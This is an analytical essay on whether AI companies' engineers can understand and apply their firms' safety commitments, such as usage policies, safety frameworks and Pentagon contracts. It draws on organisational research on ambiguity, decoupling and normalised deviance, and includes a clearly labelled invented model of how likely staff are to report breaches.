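# Do AI Companies' Own Technical Staff Know What Their Safety Commitments Permit?

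## What AI companies promise and what their staff need to know

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will build, test, secure, release and limit the use of those models. These companies include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google. Some commitments concern what a model can do. For example, a company may promise to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until safeguards are ready. Other commitments restrict what customers can do with a model, such as a ban on using it to aim weapons. Companies often call their firmest commitments "red lines".

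Regulators and outside researchers see little of the daily work inside an AI company, so noticing when it departs from its promises falls partly to its technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, test, secure and deploy the models. They can do this only if they know what the company has promised and can apply it to their own work, and there are reasons to doubt that they always can. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker argues that the leading companies' rules on military use are vague and change often, which keeps their leaders' options open, and that the companies should be much franker with their own employees about those rules. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on such policies, so her judgement is informed, but it covers only military rules.

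### The layers of a commitment

A company may make the same promise, in writing or in speech, in as many as six places. The most visible is the public principle, a short statement of values or red lines on a website. The safety framework is longer and lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework. The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the models. A contract with a particular customer can repeat, tighten or loosen the usage policy.

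The remaining two layers, internal procedures and spoken assurances, are directed at staff. Internal procedures turn promises into steps for staff to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines an incident response plan with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams must be told. Spoken assurances are what leaders tell employees directly, often at company-wide meetings. In February 2026, as OpenAI negotiated a deal with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the terms at such a meeting. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a set of technical, policy and human controls between the model and its use. He also said that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

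The layers can conflict, as they do in the same deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three red lines, one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract extract in the same post contains a narrower prohibition. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An engineer who had read only the red line would conclude that the technology may never direct autonomous weapons, but under the contract the answer depends on where law, regulation or policy requires human control.

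OpenAI responds that it does not rely on the contract wording alone. It runs the models only in the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons. It also keeps control of the safety stack and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards may well be enough, but an employee who wants to check the red line has to know how the models are deployed as well as what the contract says. The assurance about refusals is even harder to trace. The published extract of the contract has no clause on it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the full contract does.

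Sometimes the customer dictates the contract terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered that the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The legal publication Lawfare reads the order as, in effect, removing any vendor restrictions beyond those in law.

Probably few employees have read every layer. Anyone can read the principles, the framework and the usage policy, but contracts normally stay with the lawyers, sales staff and engineers who serve that customer. In a classified deployment, only people with clearance can see how the customer uses the model. Spoken assurances reach only the people who hear them. Even the public commitments are spread across several documents. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps it alongside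 the Preparedness Framework, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Five questions for an employee

A commitment is legible when the staff it concerns can work out what it requires, permits and forbids in a case before them. In practice that means being able to answer five questions:

1. Does the rule cover this model, this partner and this customer?
2. What does it forbid?
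3. What exceptions exist, meaning permissions, written or unwritten, to depart from the general rule?
4. Who may decide a doubtful case, or waive the rule?
5. Which version is in force?

A commitment can be legible without being strict or detailed. The rule "Ask the general counsel before starting any work for a military customer" leaves everything to management, yet any employee can follow it. A page of precise prohibitions is much less useful to an engineer who hasn't heard about an exception the company has granted. So a company that wants room for judgement can still have legible commitments, provided its staff know which decisions are left to judgement and who makes them.

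### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at an AI company whose usage policy has the same wording as Anthropic's. Her manager asks her to adapt a model to sort drone video and put the most urgent clips at the top of an analyst's queue. The customer is a defence ministry, which buys access to the model through a cloud company. The manager adds that "legal has cleared it".

She can mostly tell who is covered. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products built on it. No industry is excluded outright, so a defence ministry is a user like any other. It is harder to tell which rules apply to the model, because the safety framework may also apply, and she would need to know whether she has changed the model enough to require new tests. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI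 treats further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as a possible reason to update its risk report. Under a rule like that, she would have to judge what counts as a material change for a video sorter.

Whether the policy forbids the job depends on facts she lacks. Anthropic prohibits the development of software or components for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Its rules on surveillance also prohibit tracking people without their consent, and they name battlefield management as an example. The job seems to be allowed if the analyst is looking for families stranded by a flood, but it is plainly prohibited if the analyst is choosing vehicles to strike. Many ordinary intelligence tasks fall between those two cases, with the analyst passing a clip to a colleague who passes it to someone else. The developer may not know where the clips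 go, though the ministry does. For instance, under Anthropic (2024), a set of commercial terms for customers on a partner's cloud, the company received data on the volume of use but not the customer's content.

Anthropic reserves the right to make exceptions for certain government customers through contracts that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal authorities, if "in Anthropic's judgment" the contract's limits and safeguards are adequate. The engineer therefore cannot tell from the prohibition and the exception clause alone whether the job is allowed. She needs to know whether this ministry has such a contract and what is in it.

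Her manager's remark about legal only partly answers the question of who decides. The exception clause refers to the company's judgement without naming an office, so she cannot tell whether a lawyer's approval settles the matter. She also cannot tell whether the lawyer saw the same description of the task that she did. Naming the decision-maker and keeping a written record of the decision would help her more than a longer policy.

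Finally, she needs the right version. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, five weeks after the company announced it, so a project begun in October would have spanned two versions. Whether the new one binds an existing customer depends on the contract. The 2024 cloud terms incorporated the usage policy and let Anthropic update it, so the customer's obligations changed with the policy. OpenAI says part of its Pentagon contract works the opposite way, holding the department to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing even if those laws later change. The contract itself gained new wording on surveillance within days. Safety frameworks change too. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026, with a public log of the changes. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another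 version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The engineer in this example has read the policy carefully, but she can answer only the first question with much confidence. Rereading the policy would not help, because she also needs a contract, a fact about the customer and the name of a decision-maker.

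### Ignorance, vagueness and disagreement

An employee who objects to a company's conduct, or doesn't object, may not know the rule, may know it but find it vague, or may understand it and think it wrong. Outsiders may not be able to tell which.

People can be unaware of a rule even when it isn't secret. Anthropic had long prohibited running networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but it acknowledged in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the restrictions were "scattered across" its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Someone who had read only one of those sections could have missed much of the rule. Anthropic has since gathered the restrictions into a single section.

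A commitment can remain vague even to people who read it carefully. After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer either to progress in AI capabilities overall or to the productivity of researchers. The company specified the first meaning in April. Shoker describes a case that would be harder to settle by redrafting. A few employees of leading AI companies knew the "lawful purposes" wording but could not tell what it would prevent, and they asked whether it was a strong enough barrier against misuse. Shoker answered that it depends, because officials reinterpret the law and people disagree about what adequate human supervision of a weapon means.

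Disagreeing with a company's decision is different from misunderstanding it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner recounts a campaign inside Google against its deal with the Pentagon, which the company signed after senior managers had insisted that it would not give in. He complains that powerful people failed to keep their promises on AI ethics. One can dispute that judgement, but he seems to have understood what was at stake.

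Ignorance, vagueness and disagreement need different remedies. A company can cure ignorance by showing people the document, and it can reduce vagueness by rewriting a clause or naming someone to rule on hard cases. Neither step will satisfy an employee who objects to the policy itself. Evidence of one problem is also not necessarily evidence of another. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI spent months deliberating over whether employees would accept the military's use of its chatbot for "all lawful uses". That is good evidence that management took dissent seriously, but it doesn't show whether employees understood what the phrase would allow.

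### Who oversees safety inside a company

The board or one of its committees sits at the top. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which the OpenAI Foundation says is responsible for safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Below it, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior people from different parts of the company recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and has a say in choosing directors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that both must approve when the company goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what already exists.

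Specific officers handle the work between board meetings. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists who may propose changes to it, including the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Ordinary staff are not on that list, but the framework includes "employee escalation" among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press.

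Technical staff can be counted on to detect breaches partly because they see how tests are run, while directors and advisory groups rely largely on reports written by others. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. The staff who ran those tests could have noticed these lapses immediately, though Anthropic, which judged the risk minimal, reported them after its own review and did not credit an employee's report. Staff who work with customers may also see things that directors don't. OpenAI, for example, has promised to place engineers with security clearances at the Pentagon, where they may see uses that a director never will. But an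 employee must also recognise a breach and decide to report it, and some breaches go unreported because one of these steps fails. California law requires developers to tell certain staff about their right to report.

### What outsiders can find out

The public texts are easy to study and support fairly firm conclusions about what an employee could learn from them, but contracts and internal messages are mostly secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which The Intercept obtained only by suing for them. Many of the documents were heavily redacted, and just one contract reflected work on classified networks. It also took a court case to bring out the emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael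 argued over guardrails, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*. Lawfare argued that nobody could assess whether the red lines in that dispute were enforceable without knowing which type of contract the parties had used.

This secrecy is part of the case for relying on staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and argued that clear protections for whistleblowers could bring out more information than developers choose to disclose. But the secrecy also makes it hard to measure what staff understand. Most of the public testimony comes from people who had a reason to speak, often because they had quit or were protesting. There is usually no public record of employees who read a contract, found it clear and kept working, or of those who never learned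 that it existed.

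## How commitments become vague or unwritten in organisations

There is very little evidence from AI companies about what their staff understand, but sociologists and management scholars have studied similar problems for decades in schools, hospitals, the US space agency and the US military. They have found several ways in which people's understanding of a rule can come to differ from the rule itself. Leaders may leave the wording vague on purpose. An organisation may adopt a policy mainly to satisfy outsiders. Staff may get used to departing from a rule that was once clear, or may rely on promises that nobody wrote down. None of this research is about AI companies, so it can suggest what to look for in them but can't show that they have the same problems.

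### Vague wording as a choice

In the early 1980s, most people who taught or studied communication in organisations recommended clarity. Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in 1984 that clarity was a poor measure of good communication, because people at work have several, often conflicting goals, and a less clear message sometimes serves them better. He called this strategic ambiguity, meaning wording left open on purpose so that people with different aims can all accept it. His argument was conceptual and used examples from politics and international relations rather than resting on a single case.

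*Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) identifies three uses of vague wording described in Eisenberg's work. It lets people who disagree present a shared position, because they can agree on an abstract statement. It helps an organisation change direction, because members can feel that the old goal still stands while its meaning shifts. It also protects those in charge, because they can disown any interpretation that becomes awkward. The review includes a merger in which negotiators removed detail about the services at each site from early drafts of one principle so that everyone would be comfortable signing.

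An AI company's safety researchers, sales staff, investors and government customers want different things, so on Eisenberg's account we would expect its commitments to be general enough for all of them to agree to. A cautious researcher and an impatient sales director could both sign an invented commitment such as "We will not release a model until its risks are acceptable", and they might not discover that they disagreed until someone had to decide on a particular release.

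In Eisenberg's view, ambiguity depends on the speaker, the message and the listener together, so a detailed text can be as ambiguous as a slogan if readers interpret it in ways its author did not intend. The length of a safety framework is therefore a poor guide to how well staff understand it, and asking them what they think it means is a better test.

How technical staff understand a vague safety commitment may depend heavily on their managers. Markham studied ambiguous messages in one workplace in the 1990s. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Ambiguous Communication*, employees were free to interpret the messages themselves but understood them as their managers told them to. They could see the problems with the ambiguity but persuaded themselves that it was natural. In an AI company with the same habits, engineers would interpret a vague commitment the way their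 managers did.

### Policies that satisfy outsiders

An organisation can also have a precise policy that has little to do with its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules, offices and programmes because society expects them to. Having these brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves. The usual explanation had been that formal rules, offices and programmes coordinate work, but researchers kept finding that people inside organisations broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

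General rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different outside groups may contradict each other. Strict enforcement would expose these problems, so the organisation keeps its formal structure but lets the work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals, keep goals vague and collect little data on results. Meyer and Rowan's main examples were schools and hospitals. They wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

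Such an organisation keeps running because its members assume everyone is acting in good faith. They avoid awkward questions and overlook anomalies. Meyer and Rowan thought this confidence was often sincere rather than fraudulent, and that it might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules didn't suit the work.

Meyer and Rowan expected formal rules to be decoupled from practice where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but a school's output is much harder to appraise. They grouped research and development units with schools. An AI company seems to belong in both groups. Customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code, but hardly anyone can tell whether a safeguard would stop a capable terrorist. So one would expect such a company to manage its product tightly and its safety promises more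 loosely, safety documents to look alike across companies whose practices differ, and companies to avoid producing evidence of their own shortcomings. Anthropic's published admission that it completed a round of evaluations late counts somewhat against the last prediction.

Later researchers have found decoupling in large companies. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large US corporations that were under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they had their managers under control. One way to show this was to announce a share buyback programme. Some companies carried out their programmes, while at others the plans remained largely symbolic.

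Such a gap can arise without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that companies facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. An engineer who finds that her team doesn't follow the company's safety framework would need to know more before concluding that anyone had meant to deceive.

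A company may also do everything its policy requires and still miss the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. As outsiders demand more accountability, organisations actually implement their policies, including many with an unclear connection to the goal. Bromley and Powell expect this to lead to increasingly complicated internal structures, constant reform and resources diverted from the main goal.

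Suppose an AI company promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge and runs every test on time, but the tests poorly predict what a malicious user could do. The public is no safer, yet an employee who checks the company's conduct against the written procedure will find nothing to report. To raise the problem, she would have to know what the tests were for and feel free to say they weren't achieving it. Frequent revisions of safety frameworks would fit Bromley and Powell's picture of constant reform, but a company that was learning quickly from its mistakes would also revise often, so the number of versions is weak evidence for either explanation.

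### Clear rules that wear away

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Before Columbia, pieces of insulating foam had repeatedly broken off and struck the shuttle. Neither the erosion nor the foam loss was supposed to happen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off one part, the left bipod ramp, on a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

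Vaughan calls the process that led to both accidents the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find damage, study it and conclude that the machine was safe to fly. The next flight might come back with less damage or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked too unusual to recur, while others happened so often that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was behaving as expected. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was no threat, until staff no longer saw it as a deviation.

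Schedule pressure contributed. NASA stopped flights to repair clear threats to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to thoroughly analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Staff had also followed all the rules, which reassured them that they had done everything possible for safety.

NASA's four-level review before each launch was adversarial and open to all, but it did not correct the project teams' misjudgments about anomalies, because senior reviewers depended on those teams for information and analysis. Once a team had concluded that an anomaly was acceptable, the next level up started from that conclusion. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem even though no one hid the facts and everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and the foam.

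The same thing could happen to a safety framework without any change to its text. In a hypothetical case, a team tests a new model and gets a result close to a danger threshold. The team finds a plausible explanation, the company releases the model, and nothing bad happens. When the next model produces the same result, the team already has an explanation. After several releases, the team sees as routine a result that would once have stopped a launch, and the summary sent to the board's safety committee describes it that way. A newcomer might be more likely to object than an experienced colleague.

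Vaughan's evidence is limited because she worked backwards from two disasters. Engineers in many fields accept small anomalies, often correctly, and no inquiry follows when they are right. Her work shows how a group can persuade itself to dismiss a warning, but not how often groups that accept an anomaly are wrong.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, called a related process practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He studied the accidental shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq in April 1994, which killed all 26 people on board the helicopters. The National Interest's *Tragedy* describes one cause. The air tasking order, the schedule of flights the air force relied on, had no detailed information about the helicopters. The controller in the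 radar aircraft therefore did not pass any on, and the fighter pilots didn't know friendly helicopters were in the area.

Snook's explanation centres on local adaptation, according to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*. Each unit adjusts the central rules to suit its own work, and each adjustment makes sense locally. The danger comes when units whose practices have diverged have to rely on one another. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* treats the shootdown Snook studied as a failure of control at each level of the system, which puts more of the responsibility on those who should have kept practice in line with procedure.

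This sort of drift seems plausible in an AI company with many teams. The evaluation team might count a fine-tuned model as a new model that needs testing, while the product team counts it as the old model with small changes. Both habits could work well for months, until the product team releases a fine-tuned model assuming that the evaluation team has tested it.

### Knowledge and promises that nobody writes down

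Some knowledge is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka later applied the idea to companies. In his best-known example, engineers at the Japanese firm Matsushita could not get a home bread machine to knead dough properly. A software developer then trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough, and the engineers built that motion into the machine.

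Experienced safety staff probably have tacit knowledge too. Someone who has tested many models may sense that an odd answer is worth following up, even though no written threshold covers it. If she leaves, her successor inherits the document but not the judgement needed to apply it well. Nonaka's example suggests that a company can recover some of this knowledge by having newcomers work beside experienced staff and then writing down what they learn. By contrast, a manager could describe an exception for one customer in a sentence, so if it stays unwritten, someone was careless or preferred it that way.

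Promises can also be unwritten. In 1989, Denise Rousseau, an organisational psychologist, used the term "psychological contract" for employees' beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. These beliefs may come from a job interview, a speech or years of custom, and the employer might not share them or even know about them. Sandra Robinson and Rousseau surveyed graduates of an American management school for a study published in 1994, and more than half said an employer had broken such a promise.

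AI companies recruit partly on their safety missions, so their staff are likely to hold such beliefs. Sam Altman's spoken assurance to OpenAI employees about model refusals could create one. Two engineers who joined a year apart may have heard different assurances and so hold the company to different commitments. Both may feel betrayed by a policy change the company was formally entitled to make, while colleagues who heard no such assurance see nothing wrong.

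### Is ambiguity a fault?

Scholars disagree about whether organisations should try to get rid of ambiguity. Eisenberg thought it essential to organising. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) report that some scholars see ambiguity as a resource that lets people with different interests act together, while others, such as Alvesson and Sveningsson, call it an "ugly" feature of organisations that is hard to remedy because nobody knows what to fix.

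There is evidence that vague commitments can be useful. Cappellaro and colleagues describe how New Zealand's main science-funding agency used open language to signal the direction of a reform while it was still developing the policies and procedures to carry it out. AI companies are often in a similar position. A company may know which harm it wants to prevent before it knows which test would detect the danger, and making a vague promise early may be better than waiting too long to make a precise one. A detailed rule may also turn out to prohibit harmless work, and staff will then probably find ways around it, which is how practical drift begins. Anthropic has itself argued for looser commitments.

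But the same review reports that the benefits tend not to last. Gioia and colleagues concluded that ambiguity helps launch a change but is less useful once people have to implement it and need more precise goals. In a study of responsible investment in South Africa, Feront and Bertels found that a very ambiguous framing gave a false impression of progress and concealed the differences between the parties. Vague language can also shift blame downwards, because subordinates can be accused of misreading the message if things go wrong.

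Much of the evidence in favour of ambiguity concerns goals. A university department can pursue "excellence" for years without agreeing on what it is, and may still do good work. But a red line in a safety commitment is a limit, and it is of little use unless somebody can tell when the company has crossed it. The evidence therefore supports vague wording in a mission statement much better than it supports vague wording in a prohibition.

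The best argument for ambiguity in a prohibition is flexibility, but a company can get most of that by openly giving someone discretion, as in the earlier example of a rule to ask the general counsel. Unlike open discretion, ambiguity also has the other effects Eisenberg described. It can keep people united who would object if they knew who would decide, and it makes it easier for leaders to deny responsibility afterwards. A company that chooses vague wording over open discretion may therefore want something besides flexibility.

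Clearer wording would not solve every problem. It would have done little at NASA, where staff knew about the damage but had stopped thinking of it as dangerous. Vaughan's work suggests a need for independent checks by people who do not rely on the project team's analysis. Meyer and Rowan argued that inspection lowers morale and confidence because it implies that someone may not be competent or honest. They were probably right, but the checks still seem worthwhile in work where a mistake could kill many people. A company can reduce the harm to morale by making checks routine, so that nobody takes them as an accusation.

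### Why oversight depends on recognising a breach

An employee can report a breach only if they see the event, recognise it as a breach, know a channel for reporting it and are willing to use that channel. The invented figures below illustrate how much an unclear rule can reduce the chance of a report.

Ten people see an event that breaks a commitment. Each has a 0.2 probability of recognising it as a breach, 0.6 of knowing a reporting channel and 0.5 of being willing to report. If these are independent, each person has a 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 probability of reporting. The probability that all ten stay silent is (1 − 0.06)^10, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one report. The table shows what happens when one or two of the figures change.

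| Invented case | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 46% |
| Everyone knows a channel | 65% |
| Everyone is willing to report | 72% |
| Everyone knows a channel and is willing | 89% |
| Recognition rises from 0.2 to 0.8, nothing else changes | 94% |
| Starting figures, but all ten share one reading of the rule | 19% |

In this example, making the breach easier to recognise does more than a perfect reporting channel and perfect courage combined, partly because recognition had the most room to improve. If staff already recognised most breaches but were afraid to speak, protection from retaliation would matter more. Experiments that give people clear and vague versions of a rule can help replace the invented recognition figures with measured ones.

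In the last row, people no longer interpret the rule independently. Suppose all ten have read the same unclear memo, or heard the same explanation from their manager, so that either everyone recognises the breach (with probability 0.2) or no one does. If everyone recognises it, each person reports with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The overall chance of at least one report is therefore 0.2 × 97%, or about 19%.

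Extra witnesses hardly help when they all share the same reading. Fifty independent witnesses would raise the chance of a report from 46% to about 95%, but if they share a reading, the chance can never exceed 20%, however many there are. Markham's employees adopted their managers' readings, and NASA's engineers came to share one belief about the damage, which suggests that shared readings are common enough to worry about. A large technical staff may therefore provide less oversight than its size implies.

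The model leaves out several things. Recognition and willingness are probably connected, since someone who is fairly sure a rule has been broken has more reason to risk reporting it. If so, a vague rule does more harm than the table implies. Witnesses also influence each other. One person who spots the breach may alert the rest, or the rest may talk her out of it, and each may wait for somebody else to report first. A report may also achieve nothing. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers warned of the low temperatures before Challenger's last flight but lacked enough data to persuade the managers that launching was unsafe.

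The model also leaves out false alarms, which can overwhelm a reporting system when real breaches are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for every breach there are 100 permitted events that look similar, that ten people see each one, and that each person has a 0.05 probability of mistaking a permitted event for a breach. If channels and willingness to report are the same as before, about 14 of the 100 permitted events will lead to a report. The real breach has a 46% chance of being reported, so the company would receive roughly 30 false alarms for each report of a real breach.

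Telling staff to be more suspicious could make this worse. If recognition rose to 0.8 but the mistake rate rose to 0.2, there would be about 49 false alarms for each genuine case, and the people who handle reports might stop taking them seriously. A clearer rule could raise recognition to 0.8 while cutting the mistake rate to 0.01, which would lower the ratio to about three to one.

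## What the safety frameworks tell an employee who reads them

The safety framework is probably the easiest part of a company's commitments for an employee to check. It is public, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only about twenty pages each. It also deals with the gravest risks. OpenAI's covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta and xAI.

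An employee first needs the right version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to be in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, though the company promised in August 2026 to revise it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, released on 17 April. Meta updated its framework before releasing its Muse Spark model, according to Fortune (2026). An engineer who learned the rules when she joined one of these companies two years ago would now be relying on an outdated version.

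An employee at OpenAI also needs to consult the right document. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, relies on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, while OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not. One framework could therefore cover a model that the other does not.

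### Asking to see the test results

Under OpenAI's framework, employees may "request and receive a summary of the testing results" and the Safety Advisory Group's "recommendation on capability levels and safeguards". Both are "subject to certain limits for highly sensitive information".

Under this clause, an engineer who suspects that a model has crossed a danger threshold can ask what the tests found instead of taking her manager's word for it. OpenAI also promises to publish its testing and reasoning for major releases, so the clause matters most before a release, or for a model that only employees use.

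But she has to ask, so she must know that the clause exists and that a test took place. She gets the group's recommendation, which leadership can reject, but the clause doesn't entitle her to learn the final decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, but not to showing it to her. The limits on sensitive information are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen should not circulate around a large company. OpenAI could still say who applies those limits and whether it will tell an employee when her summary leaves something out.

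Google DeepMind's framework has no clause on informing staff. Google may tell its researchers a lot through internal channels, but if it doesn't, they have nothing in the framework to cite.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

OpenAI states plainly that its leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

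Leadership can release a model against the group's advice without breaking the framework, though an employee might assume otherwise. An employee who objects to such a release is therefore disagreeing with the policy rather than reporting a breach. Releasing a covered model without the required tests would be a breach, and a tester could recognise it without judging how dangerous the model was. A tester who isn't sure can still speak up, because the framework lets any employee raise concerns about how the company is carrying it out, as well as about potential violations.

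OpenAI's framework also has a default rule for fine-tuned models, which two teams might classify differently. If the original model was below the High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels, the fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

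Google DeepMind requires a new assessment before a modified model's external release if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and "we believe" that this could materially undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable. A team could roughly measure the first condition. The second depends on the judgment of an unspecified "we".

Google DeepMind's framework makes it hard to tell who makes decisions. It refers five times to an "appropriate governance function", which approves certain releases and reviews changes to safety cases, but does not identify it. The governance section is a single paragraph asserting that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls this section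 thin. Google's own staff may know which committee the "appropriate governance function" is, in which case the framework is clearer to them than to outsiders.

Other parts are easier to apply. When a model is capable enough to greatly speed up AI research, Google DeepMind requires a risk review before "high-risk internal deployments". A glossary defines these as employee uses that could enable severe threats, and gives automating machine-learning research as an example. A researcher who wants such a model to run her experiments can see that her plan probably qualifies. Google DeepMind can also skip the full capability assessment for a small private release to a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. A hurried reader could mistake the footnote's wording, "may not be conducted", for a ban on the assessment.

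Both companies review their frameworks at least once a year. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group comments on proposed changes and leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. Google DeepMind's log lists six changes for version 3.1 but only dates for the three earlier versions.

An employee who relied on OpenAI's twelve-entry log could miss an important change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In the log, OpenAI says it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work, but it doesn't state outright that it may now release a model above the old limit if the safeguards are good enough.

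OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision brought stronger requirements and clearer guidance, and some safety experts praised its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the new text better than the old but underspecified. It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

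### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company on each criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

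Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median (20%) and the best available practice (75%) was widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis still need inventing. If so, companies could improve their governance sections fairly quickly.

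The governance criteria include risk culture, which covers whether staff feel able to speak up, and transparency, but also audit, board oversight and decision-making. The overall governance score is therefore only a rough guide to how well a framework serves employees. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. At many of these companies, an engineer with a doubt could not learn from the framework which executive was responsible for risk.

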